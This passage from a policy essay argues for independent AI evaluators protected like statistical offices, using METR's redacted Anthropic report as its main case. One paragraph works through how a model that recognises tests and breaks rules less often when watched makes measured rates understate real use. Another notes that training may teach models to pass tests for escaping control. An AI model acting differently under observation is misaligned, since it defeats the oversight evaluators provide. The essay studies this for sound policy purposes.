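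Control of methods needs more adaptation. A statistical office measures inflation in nearly the same way every month, so a sudden change in method stands out. AI evaluators often build new tests for new models, so outsiders can't easily tell a necessary change from a convenient one. Suppose evaluators compare two equally good models in ten independent ways, each with a 5% chance of showing a "significant" difference by luck. The chance of at least one such difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Evaluators who wanted one model to look better could report only a comparison that favored it.

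Evaluators should therefore be free to choose their methods, but should have to register the choice before they see any scores. Kalkar and colleagues recommend a recorded plan, a written reason for each later change, and a report that separates planned tests from exploratory ones. AISI already writes plans before testing, so it would only have to give a dated copy to someone outside the institute.

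### A fixed delay instead of a fixed date

Companies choose their models' launch dates and may change them at short notice, so an evaluator can't publish a calendar of reports for the year ahead. It could instead promise to report within 30 days of a model's release, so that everyone knows the deadline from the day of the launch.

Publishing within 30 days of a model's release seems feasible, since AISI and CAISI published four of their reports 7 to 31 days after release, although the quickest covered only a few tests. A shorter limit would help early customers more, but evaluators need some time to check that the released model is the one they tested. On launch day, they could at least announce that they have tested the model and when the report is due.

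The rule would have to define "release", because companies often give a few customers access before everyone else. The clock should probably start on the first day any paying customer can use the model. Some models never reach customers, though they may help to build the next ones. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that someone who watches only launches will miss these models. A second limit, such as 120 days after testing ends, would cover them.

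### Early access, share prices and ministers' comments

A statistical office can withhold results from nearly everyone until publication, but an AI evaluator has to share some findings earlier. The developer needs to know about a dangerous weakness to repair it, and a security agency may need time to warn hospitals or banks. The evaluator should therefore give the relevant findings early to people who can fix a weakness or protect others from it, but not to people who would only comment on them. It should publish the list of early recipients with the report.

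Some results could also move share prices. If a report reduced the value of a $500 billion company by 2%, its shareholders would lose $10 billion, more than 600 times what CAISI can spend this year. Anyone with advance knowledge of the report could profit, and the company would have a strong reason to fight it. In Britain, the pound almost stopped moving ahead of official figures after ministers lost early access to them, so letting fewer people see evaluation results early would probably reduce trading on them.

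Evaluators could also publish at a fixed hour when the developer's main stock exchange is closed, and bar their staff from owning shares in AI companies or their main suppliers. A publicly traded developer already has to restrict trading by employees who hold important unpublished information, and should apply the same restrictions to employees who see findings early. Evaluators should not delay publication because the developer's share price is likely to fall, since statistical offices publish figures that move whole markets.

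Ministers can follow the same rule as for statistics and comment separately, only after the results are out. The wait should arguably be longer than the half-hour that follows US jobs figures, because most business reporters know what an unemployment rate means but few can judge that quickly whether a model's score in a hacking test is alarming. An evaluator could also require the developer to stay silent for the same period as a condition of early access.

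### Publishing a method without publishing the questions

A statistical office can describe its methods in detail without making next month's figure less accurate, but an AI evaluator that publishes its questions may make its test unreliable. Suppose a model can solve half the questions on a 200-question test, but 40 of the 200 have leaked into its training data with their answers. If it gets those 40 right and half of the other 160, it scores 60% instead of 50%.

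The evaluators could publish a random 50 of the 200 questions and keep the other 150 secret. Outsiders could then judge what the questions are like and how the evaluators marked the answers. The published questions would also help to detect contamination. If a later model scored 80% on them and 55% on the secret ones, the gap would be about 3.6 times its standard error, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Once the test is retired, the evaluators could publish the remaining questions, unless they would help attackers.

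A revision policy for evaluations has to deal with changes in the model as well as in the score. A developer may update a model without changing its name, so a report should state exactly which version it covers. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should not carry over to a new version without review. If evaluators later use better tools and get a higher score from the same version, they should publish the new score next to the old one and explain the difference.

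Publishing methods matters more for AI evaluations than for unemployment statistics, because unemployment has an internationally agreed definition. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests for this, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has only taught a model to do well on the tests. Experts may reasonably disagree about what the evidence means, so readers need to see it as well as the evaluator's conclusion.

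Neither openness nor independence can stop a model from recognising a test. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10% of the tasks it takes to be real, but in only 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the evaluators will measure:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

The rate found in testing is less than a third of the rate in real use, even if the evaluators are honest. Evaluators can report how often the model mentioned being tested and give separate results for those cases, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. More realistic tests and records of real use would help more with this problem than any rule about ministers.

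### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Firms have to answer many official surveys, whereas AI developers can usually choose whether to let evaluators in and bargain over the terms. One example is a study by the non-profit evaluator METR, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

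METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions covered intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making its models more capable.

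The public evidence is consistent with a wide range of estimates of how much progress has sped up. METR's main calculation, based on an index of many benchmarks, put progress at 1.9 times its earlier rate, and other analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. In a year, Anthropic would make about 13 months' worth of progress at the old rate if the true figure were 1.1, and nearly three years' worth if it were 2.9. METR had more evidence for its estimate of about two, but readers can't check that evidence.

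A case from August shows why it matters that an outsider could read the private evidence. In its public risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible. But many readers would have taken it to mean a number well below two, and nobody could have corrected them without seeing the private version.

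METR could still criticise Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also disclosed that one of its team members had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

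On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report or an explanation of each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026) replied for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

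The same day, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that commercial secrecy did not prevent a committee from seeing the report in private. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that the US Congress should use its power to demand the full report.

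Anthropic's reason has some merit. If faster AI progress is dangerous, publishing methods that would speed up the company's rivals could harm everyone. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's business, so the company shouldn't be the only judge of what to cut. Byrne is right that a reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from everyone. A security-cleared technical reviewer would be a better first reader than a committee of politicians, who may not be able to interpret the data and might leak it.

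Government evaluators that rely on voluntary access can face the same bargain. A legal power to demand information, like the EU AI Office's, removes much of the developer's leverage. UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists mandatory testing before release among the questions Byrne's committee might put to the companies. Until Britain has such a law, AISI could offer every developer the same published terms and name those that refuse them. Kalkar and colleagues add that "insufficient evidence" should be a valid result of an evaluation. A company that withholds data would then get that result instead of a favourable one based on what it chose to show.

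An AI evaluator's promise of confidentiality has to be narrower than a statistical agency's. The evaluator can promise to protect trade secrets such as training methods, but not to withhold a result because it is bad.

### Secrecy and a log of withheld results

Many evaluations contain material, such as working attacks, that could help criminals, and there is a good case for keeping those parts secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this risk as one of its reasons for sharing sensitive information with evaluators instead of publishing it. But a minister can also cite security to hide a result that is only embarrassing, and outsiders can't judge whether the secrecy is justified if they don't know the result exists.

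A public log could make it harder to withhold results without a good reason. Each entry would give the date of the evaluation, its subject, the reason for withholding the result, who made the decision, and the date of the next review. An outside reviewer would read the complete result and record whether the reason was justified. With such a log, the public would know how many reports on American models CAISI has held back since its reported halt in June 2026.

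METR has already published small logs of this kind, which reveal no secrets. After its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed the three kinds of material it had redacted, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of the redactions affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

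Review of redactions is less consistent. In 2025 METR examined Anthropic's redactions to a report on sabotage by AI and found them justified on balance. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered the company's February 2026 risk report, did not consider whether it was appropriate to leave out the non-public evidence. A general rule would require this check in every evaluation.

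The log could reveal too much. If evaluators published every good result on biological weapons and withheld every bad one, attackers could infer from "result withheld" that the model was worth trying. Evaluators can avoid this by deciding before the test which kinds of detail to restrict, and restricting them whatever the result. In the rare cases where even the subject is secret, evaluators could log only the number of withheld results and leave the details with the reviewer.

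The reviewer must be able to handle classified material without depending on the minister whose decisions are under review. In the United States, an inspector general could do the job with technical help, though presidents can remove inspectors general. A reviewer chosen by the legislature for a fixed term would be better protected.

### One evaluation from plan to publication

The following protocol combines these rules in a hypothetical case. A national evaluator established by law is testing an unreleased model's hacking ability and safeguards, and the developer plans to launch the model on 1 March 2027.

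| Date in 2027 | What happens | Who sees what |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Evaluators register the tests, number of attempts, scoring rules and kinds of detail they will restrict | The reviewer gets the plan; the public sees the date and a digital fingerprint of the plan |
| 18 January | The developer provides the model, and evaluators try out settings on practice questions | The reviewer gets a note of every change to the plan and the reason for it |
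| 25 January – 12 February | Evaluators run the tests | Only the evaluators see scores, but they report urgent dangers to the developer and the security agency the same day |
| 15 February | Evaluators fix the scores and finish a draft | The developer gets the draft without the secret questions; the security agency gets all of it |
| 22 February | The developer's time to report errors and trade secrets ends | The reviewer gets the draft and all the developer's requests |
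| 26 February | The chief evaluator decides on each request in writing | The developer and the reviewer get the decisions |
| 1 March | The developer launches the model | The public sees the model's name, the unrestricted part of the plan and the due date of 31 March |
| 12 March | The reviewer approves or disputes each item in the restricted annex | The chief evaluator and the security agency get the reviewer's opinion |
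| 31 March, 7 a.m. | The evaluator publishes the report | Everyone gets the public report at once; only the developer, the security agency and the reviewer get the parts of the annex they need |
| 31 March, 8 a.m. | Ministers and the developer may comment | Everyone |
| 30 September | The reviewer re-examines the annex | The public gets whatever no longer needs protection |

The fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Changing a single word produces a different code, so when the plan comes out in March, anyone can check that it is the one from January. The restricted part has a separate fingerprint, which the reviewer can check. The fingerprints let evaluators prove that they chose their method in advance without revealing in January that the company has a new model.

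The public report gives the success rates, the number of attempts, the margins of error, the exact model version and whether its safeguards were on. It describes each weakness in general terms and lists the changes the developer asked for, except where the list would reveal a secret. The annex contains the working attacks, the secret questions and the developer's technical details. If the developer and the evaluators still disagree about a finding, the report includes both views.

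Suppose that on 22 March, after a briefing from the security agency, a minister objects that one chapter would help criminals. The minister must object in writing to the chief evaluator and may cite only security reasons, not embarrassment, trade talks or share prices. The chief evaluator has two working days to answer, and can move dangerous details to the annex but can't change a score at the minister's request.

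If the minister still objects, they can order the evaluator to withhold the chapter for 30 days. The rest of the report comes out on 31 March. The log records that the minister withheld a chapter on security grounds, and whether the reviewer agreed. On 30 April the evaluator publishes the chapter unless the minister renews the order, and renewal requires a private hearing before a parliamentary committee. A minister would have to keep making visible decisions to withhold the chapter, whereas India's ministry could withhold the jobs survey by doing nothing.

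The elected government makes the final decision on secrecy because it is responsible for national security. A minister with a loyal majority could renew the order for years, but could not hide the chapter's existence.

If the developer postpones the launch, the report is due 30 days after the new launch date or on 12 June, 120 days after testing ended, whichever comes first. If the developer withdraws the model during testing, the evaluator publishes its findings so far and explains why testing stopped. The protocol is simpler for a model that anyone can download, because evaluators can start on launch day without the developer's permission. A body as small as CAISI might have to reserve the full procedure for its most important evaluations.

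### The reform proposals

A voluntary evaluator could adopt much of this protocol immediately, but a minister could cancel it just as quickly. Several American bills would put parts of AI evaluation into law. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have CAISI license independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that check whether AI systems meet standards. These organisations would audit the most advanced models for catastrophic risks twice a year. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require very large developers to undergo such assessments every six months and would put the Commerce Department in charge of licensing.

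Legal duties would make CAISI harder to abolish, but they would not by themselves protect its director or its reports. A licensing power could make political control more damaging, because a Commerce Secretary who can replace the director within days could influence which private evaluators get a licence, and so affect tests that CAISI never sees. A bill to give CAISI a basis in law should therefore include grounds for dismissing the director, a deadline for publication and a duty to log withheld results.

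Moving the centre out of the Commerce Department would address a different problem, the department's interest in promoting American products. But the centre's location matters less than who can appoint and dismiss its leaders and approve its reports. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, is part of the Labor Department and has often published bad economic news. Moving the centre to the White House or an intelligence agency could be worse, because these institutions have more reasons to keep results secret.

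The June draft would also protect verification organisations from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This resembles the protection that Andreas Georgiou lacked in Greece, and it would help small evaluators defend themselves against rich developers. The government's own evaluators need similar protection. However, the draft would override some state laws on AI, which could be a lot to give up for this protection.

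Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require large developers to have an annual audit for catastrophic risks from 2028, by auditors who are financially independent of them. California's law of September 2026 lets organisations apply for official status as evaluators but does not require companies to use them. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five such organisations. The Illinois law goes furthest because large developers there cannot decline the audit.

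Private evaluators face pressure from customers rather than ministers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their securities and could go to another agency if they disliked the grade. Kalkar and colleagues want AI companies to pay compulsory fees into a common fund, whose administrator would choose the evaluator. Companies would then pay for the tests without being able to reward a lenient evaluator. They also argue that evaluators should not sell advice to the companies they evaluate. The World Bank had this conflict of interest when it was both rating and advising Saudi Arabia.

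The common fund is the strongest part of the plan. The rest is elaborate, with seven kinds of supporting body, including a licensing authority, an arbitrator and a panel for disputed findings. There may not be enough qualified people to staff them all. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they are not neutral about whether such a market should exist.

After comparing nine auditing systems in other fields, Merlin Stein and co-authors recommended in 2024 that public bodies take a direct part in the safety tests that need the deepest access to a model. Private firms could carry out simpler tests and check companies' management and security under public supervision. A public body can more easily hold classified findings, but this arrangement also exposes the most sensitive tests to political pressure, so public evaluators need their legal protections before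 they take on this role. Having both kinds of evaluator test some models would help, because a minister and a paying customer would rarely want the results distorted in the same way.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse for evaluations, which could make scattered results easier to find and compare. It would mislead readers if it contained only what governments and companies chose to publish, so it would be more useful if it also held the registered plans and the log of withheld results.

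### Would a protected evaluator lose influence?

Ministers may prefer advice from people they can control, so if an independent evaluator can embarrass them, they may stop consulting it and rely on a unit that works in secret. The United States already has such an alternative in the classified testing process that President Trump ordered in June 2026. Developers might also offer less access to a body that is certain to publish, as METR feared they might after criticism.

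These are real drawbacks, and nobody can say how large they would be because no AI evaluator has yet had strong legal protection. But under the protocol above, security officials would still get the full findings two weeks before launch and six weeks before the public report, though they would lose control over them. A law could also require the government to publish a written response to the evaluator's findings when it approves or restricts a model, which would make the findings harder to ignore.

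An evaluator that seems to be under political control loses influence over what people believe. In Argentina, the official inflation figure barely changed what people believed about prices. If foreign governments, companies and voters disregarded an AI evaluation in the same way, it would be of little use even to the ministers who controlled it. CAISI's warnings about Chinese models, for example, are meant to persuade buyers in other countries, who have no reason to trust the US Commerce Secretary.

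### Statistician or regulator?

A statistician describes the economy, while an AI evaluator may influence whether a company can sell its product. Critics could reasonably say that this power needs political control and a right of appeal. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress would allow government action only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Under that rule, the evaluator's use of the word "imminent" could decide whether the government may act. Those with an interest in the decision would then pressure the evaluator.

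It would be better to ask the evaluators for a measurement and leave the decision to someone else. Suppose the government has decided to review any model that can complete a simulated attack at least 25% of the time. The evaluators run the test 20 times and the model succeeds six times. Its measured rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. The evaluators should report all of this, and perhaps run more tests. Whether to delay the model on such evidence depends on how much risk the country should accept, which is a question for ministers or a regulator. The company could challenge that decision in court.

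Statistical agencies already separate measurement from policy. An inflation rate may determine how much pensions rise, but the statisticians who calculate it do not decide how generous pensions should be.

The separation is harder to keep when evaluators also give advice. AISI helps developers repair the weaknesses it finds, which probably makes models safer, but an evaluator who suggested a repair may be too quick to conclude that it works. Different staff should test the repaired model. Ministers who have only a few days to decide on a release will also ask the chief evaluator what to do, and the evaluator should be allowed to answer. The evaluator should finalize the scores before giving any advice, and put the advice in a separate document, so that later disputes about the policy do not become a reason to change the scores.
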